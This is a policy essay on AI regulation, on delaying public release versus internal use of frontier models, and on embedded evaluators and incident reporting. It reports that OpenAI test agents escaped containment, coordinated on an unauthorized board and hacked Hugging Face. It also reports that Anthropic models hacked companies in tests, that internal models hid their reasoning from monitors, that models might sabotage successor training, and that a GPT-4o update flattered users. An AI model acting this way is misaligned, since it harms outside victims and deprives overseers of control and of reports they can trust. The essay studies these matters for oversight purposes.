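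New York's RAISE Act, which Bores sponsored, imposes similar requirements from the start of 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law, which has no such ban. Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028. Researchers have complained for years that companies assess their own models. Audits address that problem, and ordinary users would have little reason to notice them.

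Other laws are much more closely connected to what people went through. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Every three hours, the companies must also remind users they know are minors that the chatbot is a machine. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot, supported the law. The federal Take It Down Act of May 2025 requires websites to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a request. Teenage girls campaigned for that law after classmates made fake nude pictures of them.

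These two laws are the best evidence for premise 3, since harm led to public pressure and then to rules within about three years of ChatGPT's launch. But most of the pressure came from victims and their families, not from people who had learned about AI by using it. The laws also deal with harms that a parent or legislator can grasp from a single case, whereas a slight decline in millions of students' writing would not be apparent from any one student.

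The US government acted fastest where the evidence was technical. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary system in which developers give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. That month, The Express Tribune reports, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. The government was concerned that foreign militaries or hackers would misuse such models, and it relied on evidence from security specialists and companies. Critics complained that officials were choosing the "trusted" organizations unfairly and without explanation.

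The midterm elections of November 2026 gave voters a more direct say. The law firm WilmerHale found that candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centers, and children's use of chatbots. People can lose a job or pay a higher bill because of AI without ever using it. In a sense they are still learning from its deployment, but only by suffering the harm.

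The newsletter Transformer judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly while groups favoring safety rules had done well, which suggests that lobbying money has not yet blocked political action. Four years after ChatGPT's launch, Congress has not passed a general law on the most capable models. The Democrats won both houses and take control in January 2027, but any bill would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

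## What waiting means when models are used inside laboratories

Laws on AI have come years after its use began, so slowing AI down might give lawmakers time to catch up. But if a company delays only the public release of a model, its staff can keep using it to build a stronger one.

### What the extra time is for

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when an open letter proposed one, because models then could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or hacking. He wrote that studying them to prevent such behavior would have been like learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

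Today's models misbehave in these ways, so researchers can already study the problem. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk of a disaster, if developers spent it on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend). He says it would also give the public time to deliberate.

Two developments persuaded Amodei. The first was that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, and progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. The second was a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by a swarm of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to be taking a test. The attack did little damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over computers across the whole internet.

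His 2023 view is consistent with Fisher's point that postponing a decision has value only if somebody learns in the meantime. Alignment researchers can learn from an unreleased model if the company gives them access, but the public can't. A year of delay might therefore be useful for alignment research and still do little for public deliberation.

It is also unclear how anyone would know when to stop waiting. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. Companies publish their models' scores on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests.

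Others object to who would set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei is sincere but notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Karpf thinks companies shouldn't shape their own regulation and that outside monitoring fails unless a government enforces it.

### A waiting period before self-improvement

In November, Amodei proposed a law with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. Companies have done this in modest ways for years, for example by having a model write code that filters training data. Amodei wants to prevent the extreme case, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. He suggests a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days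 at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could make the period much longer.

Anthropic is trying a shorter version by itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Staff can meanwhile use it for other work, and the company does not have to release it. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment. Amodei called this "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

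The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a 14-day wait is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude would take AI beyond Anthropic's control. Six 14-day waits would then delay that point by 84 days.

Even that is generous, as Häggström acknowledges, because it assumes that no progress happens during the waits. In practice staff would carry on with the previous model. Suppose a new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one did. In a wait of *w* days, staff do work that the new model would have let them finish in *w*/*s* days, so the wait costs them

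*w* × (1 − 1/*s*) days.

A 60-day wait delays research by 10 days if the new model makes research 1.2 times as fast, by 30 days if it doubles the speed, and by 54 days if it makes research ten times as fast. With a doubling, Häggström's six short waits delay research by 42 days instead of 84. A waiting period therefore delays research only slightly while each model is a little better than the last, and much more once models improve in large jumps.

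Two groups have made more detailed estimates using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. The table shows how long each waiting period would delay three milestones. The estimates for research and white-collar work are from *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), and those for superintelligence are from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

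| Waiting period | AI fully automates AI research | AI automates nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later (for a 60-day wait) |
| 14 days | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |

These forecasts are uncertain, and they do not confirm one another because they share a model. If they are right, a 60-day wait would gain much less time than the year or two Amodei wants, as Gould and Bostock point out. Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continued during the delay.

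### How delaying only release can backfire

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, warned in January 2025 against focusing on pre-release tests. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* explains that such tests suit cars and toys, which mainly endanger their buyers, but a powerful AI model can endanger other people before it is released. Thieves might steal its weights, employees might misuse it, or the model might pursue unintended goals. A test just before release comes too late to prevent any of these.

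*Beware delaying public deployment*, which dates from about late June 2026, goes further and argues that delaying release can make things worse. The full argument, including points that other writers have added since, makes five claims:

1. A company's internal models keep advancing while the public waits.
2. The company uses them to build their successors.
3. This use is more dangerous than public release.
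4. A wide internal-public gap concentrates power in a few companies.
5. It also leaves the public uninformed until it is too late to act.

There is good evidence of a gap between Anthropic's internal and public models. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, used a METR chart to compare them from late February to late September 2026. The best internal model was ahead by an average of about 5 points on an index of capabilities. The chart dates each internal model from when most employees could use it, so a smaller group may have had it earlier. Over those seven months, Anthropic went from an early version of Mythos to a system called Model 4, so holding back Mythos evidently did not stop the company from building its successors.

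A lag of a few months matters more as progress speeds up. *Model access for third-parties*, an essay from the summer of 2026, predicts that public models will trail internal ones by three to six months. In the projections it uses, the best model in June 2028 makes software research 2.8 times as fast, and a model three months older makes it about twice as fast, which gives insiders an advantage of 1.4 to 1. By May 2029 the speedups are 1,700 times and 84 times, so the same three-month lag gives insiders an advantage of about 20 to 1. Nobody has built AI like this, and the essay says its figures probably overstate the disadvantage to outsiders, who do other kinds of work.

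The lag before release may also grow. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives three reasons in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026). To release a model, a company has to build filters and interfaces, consult lawyers and train the model for tasks such as designing slides, none of which helps it build a successor. It may also fear that releasing models that threaten more jobs will provoke the government. Income from today's customers also matters less to a company that expects to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first.

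*Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes a passage in which Patel cites a leaked investment letter. The letter estimates that Anthropic's own staff and systems account for about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10 percent in the first half of the year. However, companies still need revenue from customers to pay for training, so they have a strong reason to keep releasing better models for now.

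There is also strong evidence that AI helps to build its successors. METR studied Anthropic in October 2026 and found that the company's models were advancing in capability about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to a summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), AI's contribution to the research probably explains most of the acceleration. Models are still a long way from building their successors unaided.

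It is harder to establish whether internal use is more dangerous than release. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that an AI capable of taking over the world would get its goals from the earlier AI that did the research to create it. If that earlier AI had harmful goals, or served only a small group of people, a safety test at release would come too late. The successor might pretend to be safe, and competition would push the company to release it anyway. No one has seen this happen. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, though METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

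However, models have already harmed outsiders without being released. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports that OpenAI intentionally left its safeguards off during the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's models hacked three companies during its own tests, also without the safety monitoring it uses on public versions. These were tests rather than everyday internal use, but the people affected had no more protection than if the companies had released the models.

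The claim about power follows fairly directly from the gap. If only one company can use the best model, only that company gets its help with research, business and politics. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) makes a broader version of this complaint, blaming fear of superintelligence for decisions that make AI less transparent and more consolidated.

Secrecy also limits what the public can learn from outside experts. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check most of the reasons for them.

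This argument affects premise 4 of the experience argument, that early release does less harm than the learning is worth. If a company will use a model internally whether or not it releases it, keeping the model private does not avoid the risks of internal use. A comparison of release with waiting should therefore count only the harm that release adds, as well as any protection that comes from outsiders seeing the model.

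### Releasing a model before it helps build the next

Brinton proposed in November that companies be allowed to use only publicly released models for their internal AI research. He doesn't think this would slow AI enough by itself, but it is a simple rule that would let companies keep earning money. In December, Patel proposed amending Amodei's waiting period so that a company could not use a model to build its successor until the model had been available to the public for at least 90 days.

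Mythos shows how much difference this could make. Anthropic first deployed a version internally on February 24, 2026, and released Fable 5, a model of the same class, on June 9. Patel would let the 90 days for Mythos start with Fable's release, so they would have ended on September 7, more than six months after the internal deployment, even without counting the weeks when Fable was unavailable. A company bound by the rule would presumably have tried to release sooner.

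Patel doesn't want companies to release models before their safeguards are ready. He argues that a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous to use for building its successor, because that use raises the same safety problems and others too. If a company's monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a biological weapon, the company can't trust them to catch one that secretly sabotages research.

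This is convincing about monitoring but not about every danger. A model that obeyed all its users would be dangerous in public, because some users want weapons, but it might be a dependable research assistant for carefully chosen staff. Conversely, a model could behave well with the public and still sabotage the training of its successor, where it might have more to gain. AdamYedidia found Patel's essay persuasive overall but doubted that 90 days without trouble would be good evidence that a model is safe to use for self-improvement.

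The rule could also tempt a company in a close race to release a model too soon. Since the 90 days begin only at release, each week spent improving safeguards would delay the start of work with the new model by a week. A regulator would have to judge whether the safeguards were good enough. Amodei's version avoids this because its waiting period starts when training ends, but it does not require the company to show the model to anyone.

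*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* proposes a compromise in which a company that uses a model internally must also offer it to researchers at rival companies. A better research model would then give its owner no advantage over those rivals, so companies would have less reason to race to build one. The essay concedes that the rule would probably speed up AI at first by helping companies that were behind, and the public would still not see the models.

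### Misuse, rivals and slower development

The main objection to a small gap between internal and public models is that criminals would get powerful models sooner. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. It considers the effect over roughly one to five years unclear, because release also shows people what the risks are and lets more defenders use the model. Over a longer period, it expects delay to do harm by leaving society less prepared.

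A company could keep its public models permanently behind its best ones, so that defenders with special access had an advantage. But this would take discipline and cost a lot of revenue. If a much stronger model reached the public later anyway, people would have to adapt to a sudden jump rather than a series of small steps.

Public models also help rivals, which may be the biggest disadvantage of release, according to the same essay. Rivals can use a released model to automate their own research, or train a weaker model on its answers. This speeds up AI development across the field and shrinks the leader's advantage. Patel suggests that public versions could refuse to do advanced AI research. Refusals would protect the leader, but they would also hide from users the ability that worries people most, and they can hinder safety research. According to a comment on *Model access for third-parties*,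 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, had no access to a version of Fable without its restrictions on AI research.

Delaying release might also slow development, which would undercut much of the argument that delay backfires. A company that sells less has less money for training, and a government that has learned to block releases may go on to restrict internal use. *Beware delaying public deployment* calls this "very possible" but argues that people who are counting on it should say so. The evidence from Anthropic so far suggests otherwise, since its internal models kept advancing while the public waited for Mythos. The effect could be larger at a company with less money, or if the delay lasted for years.

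### Employees who doubt that release is safe

Some people at AI companies doubt that waiting a few months would be enough. Mills reported in Axios on November 24, 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Sources described models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that sometimes hid their reasoning or gave human monitors a misleading account of it. Insiders disagree about whether anyone can fix these problems. The sources are anonymous, so readers can't tell how common these views are or check the tests.

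One option under discussion is to keep future frontier models for internal use and give outsiders access only through products for fields such as science and mathematics. The public might then benefit from a new drug or a proof without using the model that produced it. If the employees are right about the models, this option has the weakness Patel describes, because staff would rely on a model they could not control to do work that affects every later model.

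OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Only Anthropic's spokesperson directly addressed internal use, saying that the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic may slow down or hold back even if doing so hurts the company.

*The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026), written for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, calls for safeguards on risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors" as well as on public releases. Amodei's proposed law would provide some of these safeguards. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or deploy one internally, and the government could block training, internal deployment or release if the risk to the public was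 unacceptable.

### Disagreements about facts and about what to delay

Some of these writers largely agree about the dangers but want companies to delay different things.

| Proposal | Public release | Use in AI research | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Government can block it | Wait 60 to 90 days after training | Slow down but don't stop |
| Patel | Wait until safeguards are ready | Wait until 90 days after release | Slower because of the wait |
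| Brinton | No set delay | Wait until release | Needs further measures |
| *Beware delaying public deployment* | Don't delay this alone | Ideally wait until release | Delay if release is delayed |

Patel and Amodei both think rapid self-improvement is dangerous and that a waiting period would help. They disagree about whether the public should have the model in the meantime. The answer depends partly on how much the public's knowledge is worth and how much misuse is acceptable in return, so better forecasts of AI progress would not settle the disagreement.

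Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about facts. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so he favors pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the time to seek an international agreement. A domestic slowdown may be enough if Amodei is right about how long alignment will take, but if Lifland is right, even a 90-day wait is only a start.

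There is also a factual dispute about how companies influence one another. Amodei argues that a leading company can draw its rivals toward safer practices, though he admits that its lead also speeds up the field. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) replies that Anthropic's lead encourages others to race toward superintelligence as well, and that its safety practices are too weak to make up for this.

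Häggström disagrees with Amodei about what a company should do alone. Amodei would accept 60 to 90 days if the rules applied to every frontier company, but Anthropic has committed itself to only 14. Häggström believes that a company on course to destroy the world has a duty to delay or prevent this whatever its competitors do. He would want Anthropic to stop even if a less careful company took its place, though someone who shares his view of the danger could reject his conclusion for that reason.

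## Ways to inform the public without general release

Premise 5 of the experience argument is that no safer route gives people the same knowledge as early release. People learn from general release what it is like to live and work with a model, but they learn little about how often the model fails badly or how well its developer controls it. An alternative can therefore be worth having even if people learn only part of what they would from release, and a society can combine several alternatives.

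### Demonstrations and supervised access

In a live demonstration, a presenter runs a model in front of legislators or the public but keeps control of it. In May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a hearing on AI by playing audio of a computer-generated copy of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. Viewers could grasp within a minute how easy it had become to fake a voice, without having the software themselves. A developer could also show legislators an unreleased model breaking into a test copy of a bank's system.

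The presenter of a demonstration controls what the audience learns. A company seeking investment could show the best of fifty attempts, and a campaigner could show the worst. An independent body could reduce this problem by choosing the tasks and publishing the success rate over many attempts. The result also depends on the software around the model. Irene Solaiman, now Hugging Face's chief policy officer, pointed out in October that better software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). An hour-long demonstration also can't show long-term effects, such as how a year of using an AI companion affects a teenager.

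Supervised access lets people use the model themselves. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, organizers gave about 2,200 people 50 minutes each to look for faults in language models from eight developers. The participants saw how easily a model can go wrong, but people at a hacker conference aren't representative of the public.

A deliberative poll would work better if participants could also use an unreleased model under supervision. An independent organizer could select 1,000 citizens at random, pay them to use the model for several weeks, brief them on its risks and then ask them about specific rules. A random sample of that size measures opinion to within about three percentage points, so finding out what informed users think does not require a general release. The developer could log every session and end the trial at any time. However, the developer would still decide which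 functions participants could try, and the trial would miss effects that appear only when nearly everyone uses a model, such as lost jobs.

### Risk reports and what companies remove

Companies also publish written assessments of their models' dangers. Anyone can read them, although few people will get through one that runs to 186 pages, and most will rely on journalists. The company chooses which evidence to include and removes whatever it considers dangerous or commercially sensitive.

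Removing information from a report can mislead readers even if every published sentence is true. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in the private version was only slightly under two, and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, which had read the private version, calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

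METR found a more serious gap in the section on misaligned models. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough rather than because Anthropic's safeguards worked. The private version described real cases of worrying behavior and how Anthropic's monitoring had responded. After reading about these cases, METR judged the monitoring weaker than the public version suggested and recommended that Anthropic publish four of the redacted points.

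A report can also cover several companies at once. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR did not tie the exercise to product releases. This meant the public could learn something about models it could not use. But each company decided which of its private information METR could disclose.

### Evaluators inside the companies

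An embedded evaluator works inside a company, examines material that outsiders can't see and publishes conclusions about it. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so such tests could not have caught it.

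On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the evaluators see it privately and publish their evidence and reasoning. METR gets no customer data or legally privileged material, and normally no details of how the models are built.

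Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in categories fixed in advance, such as confidential intellectual property. Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of these categories. 春夏冬 notes that METR may tell readers what access it had. Anthropic's other evaluators work under narrower terms. At the most restricted level, Anthropic decides what they see and must approve what they publish.

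METR had accepted much weaker terms for the evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it published in June. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the evaluation, and the company could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on private information. METR (2026) wrote that the review had not changed its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

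Altman promised in September that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16 the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the four organizations publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, the Apollo team can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain Apollo's limits in public as essential.

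Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has a six-week assessment pilot with OpenAI. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff will examine at least one internal-only model but are not allowed to publish results about such models. The complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The limit on publishing matters a great deal for premise 5, because the public has hardly any other way to learn about those models.

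Safety researchers complained that OpenAI's program fell far short of Altman's promise. One told NPR that no evaluator could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

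Both companies choose their own evaluators. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what* (2026) reports that they had also sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. One of its sources said that the information a company most wants to protect can be what outsiders need to judge a model's risk.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has only the authority that Anthropic grants it and can take back. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR does not accept payment for its assessments, which removes one conflict of interest but does not solve either of these problems. A law could address the problem of authority, and Amodei included embedded evaluators among the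 requirements he proposed in November.

### How the public learned of the Hugging Face attack

Incident reports inform people about harm that has already happened, so they depend on someone noticing the harm and disclosing it. One example is METR's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was testing agents that were supposed to work in isolation. METR found that about 1,200 of the agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 had joined in breaking into Hugging Face.

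The public first heard about the attack from its victim, Hugging Face, which disclosed a break-in in mid-July and attributed it to an autonomous system of AI agents (Gil, *Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI announced in late July that the agents were its own. Its full report and METR's investigation came out on August 26, according to The AI Downside's *OpenAI's AI Agents Went Rogue and Hacked Hugging Face* (2026). If the agents had attacked only OpenAI's own computers, no outside victim could have disclosed the attack.

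Some of the most important facts came out later still. Researchers found warning signs from two months before the attack, and OpenAI acknowledged that some early signs should have led to a faster response, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (2026). On September 29, The New York Times reported that two employees had told executives months earlier that the company was not monitoring its tests properly. According to the article, as quoted by Marcus (2026) in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, executives replied that the tests needed to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. A company has little reason to disclose such an exchange in its own incident report.

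People also drew different lessons from the attack. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues that OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents and that the first reactions exaggerated what they had done. Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times* likewise blames a chain of poor human decisions. Researchers cited by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* considered the attack noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. Governments should set standards for test environments if weak containment was the main cause, but better containment will help less as models improve if the main cause was the agents' behavior.

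A legal duty to report would help only if the reports reach the public. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state, which will publish only an anonymized summary once a year.

### An incident in place of executives' warnings

Engagious, an American message-testing firm, happened to measure how people react to an account of the attack. It held separate focus groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on July 28 and 29 and August 13 and 20. In a dial test, participants listen to a message and turn a dial to show how they feel about each part.

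Engagious' July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced these warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants had never heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) calls the persuasive effect "sizable" and reports that catastrophic risks no longer seemed like implausible fearmongering.

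The weak version of the experience argument is that releasing AI makes people take it seriously. The participants' reaction counts somewhat against this, because they took AI more seriously after hearing about agents that OpenAI had never released to them. But the incident had been public for weeks and most participants had missed it, so disclosure alone doesn't ensure that people find out.

The method has serious limits. Engagious did not disclose who commissioned the tests or how many people took part. It did not assign people to the two scripts at random, and it changed other passages between rounds, so the account of the attack may not explain the whole difference. The aim was to find a persuasive case for regulation, and nobody checked whether participants understood the attack. The last session took place six days before OpenAI and METR published the full findings, so participants could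 not have heard them.

The account also seems to have changed beliefs about risk more than views on policy. Participants in the first round had already supported all six proposed rules, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

### Co-writing a scenario with an AI

An incident report can describe only what has happened. To make people think about a risk that hasn't yet affected them, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, had them write about it as part of their own lives. The system works in four steps:

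1. A participant answers questions about their circumstances.
2. The AI writes an opening in which the event reaches that person.
3. It predicts the consequences for them and arranges these into a plot, which the participant doesn't see.
4. The participant continues the story in the first person, and the AI suggests short continuations to accept or reject.

The first experiment had 1,007 American participants and was about cuts to science funding. In its scenario, the participant had to wait 14 months to see a specialist because the government had cut grants for training doctors. The second had 894 participants and was about a cyberattack on satellites. In both experiments, Ashkinaze and colleagues randomly assigned people to write with the machine about the issue, to read an expert's story about it, or to write with the machine about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

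The table shows how much higher the people who wrote about the risk scored than each comparison group, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Comparison group | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt | Read an expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk felt | Wrote about something unrelated | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for policies against it | Read an expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
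| Support for policies against it | Wrote about something unrelated | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.38 means the average writer felt closer to the risk than about 65 percent of those who read the expert's story. The machine made both risks feel closer but clearly changed policy views on only one. On science funding, views changed mainly among people who knew little about the subject.

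These experiments were well designed, but they measured how close a risk felt and which policies people supported, not how well people judged the risk. Each story begins with the event already happening, so people can't learn from writing it how likely the event is. A disaster with a one-in-a-million chance could feel as close as one with a one-in-ten chance. People already tend to give rare events too much weight when they only read about them, and a story about their own family could make this worse.

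The effect may have been greater on people who knew little about science funding because they had the most to learn, or because they had the fewest facts with which to resist a one-sided story. A company could use the same method to make a distant benefit feel close, just as expert comments moved opinion on algorithms in whichever direction the comments leaned. A fairer exercise would state the probability, have people also write about the drawbacks of the proposed policy, and then test what they know.

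### What selected testers miss

Defenders of release reasonably reply to all these alternatives that millions of people will find uses and faults that no selected group would think to look for. Suppose a fault appears once in a million uses. If 1,000 citizens each use a model 100 times, they have only about a 10 percent chance of seeing it at all. A million people using it equally often would produce about 100 cases. The testers' purposes also matter. The organizations in Project Glasswing were looking for security flaws, so they could not be expected to discover what lonely teenagers do with a chatbot.

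Evaluators can also be wrong about a company's safeguards. In its June evaluation, METR counted OpenAI's extensive monitoring of internal use as a positive sign, a few weeks before the Hugging Face attack. METR had cautioned that it could not confirm such things without deep access to internal systems. The case therefore supports embedding evaluators more than releasing the finished model, which would not have exposed a badly contained test.

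OpenAI's experience in April 2025 supports both sides. It released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, then withdrew it within days after complaints. The update had done well in OpenAI's tests, and wide use made the problem plain. But some expert testers had told the company beforehand that the model's behavior felt slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway. The testers had no power to delay the release, and the public did not learn of their concerns until afterward.

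Defenders also argue that the public may distrust what it can't check. People who think a company is exaggerating can test a released model, but they have to trust an evaluator's verdict if it is published without the evidence. Testing is a real advantage for everyday abilities, but a much smaller one for rare failures or advanced hacking, which most users couldn't check even with access to the model. People already accept verdicts on aircraft and medicines that they can't check, partly because the inspectors answer to the government rather than to the manufacturer. Anthropic has promised a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

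Premise 5 is therefore most plausible for unexpected uses and slow social effects, and least plausible for dangerous abilities and failures of control. The alternatives compare with general release as follows.

| Route | Knowledge gained | Hazard | Reversibility | Independence from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release | Everyday usefulness, unexpected uses and, with good records, rare faults | High for a dangerous model | Possible for a hosted model, but harder as people come to depend on it; impossible for published weights | High for what users can test, low for company logs |
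| Live demonstrations | That an ability exists, but not how often it works or its long-term effects | Low; may draw attention to the ability | High | Low unless outsiders choose the tasks |
| Supervised access for citizens | What use is like, and what informed users think | Low to moderate | High; the developer can end access | Moderate if outsiders run the trial |
| Published risk reports | Test results and the developer's reasoning | Low if dangerous details stay out | Nobody can recall published details | Low |
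| Embedded evaluators | How the company trains, monitors and uses its models | Low to moderate; secrets could leak | High for access, none for leaks | Moderate; the company chooses them and can redact |
| Incident reports | What has actually gone wrong, but only after the harm | Low once the flaw has a fix | Nobody can recall published details | High if a victim or regulator reports, low if only the company does |
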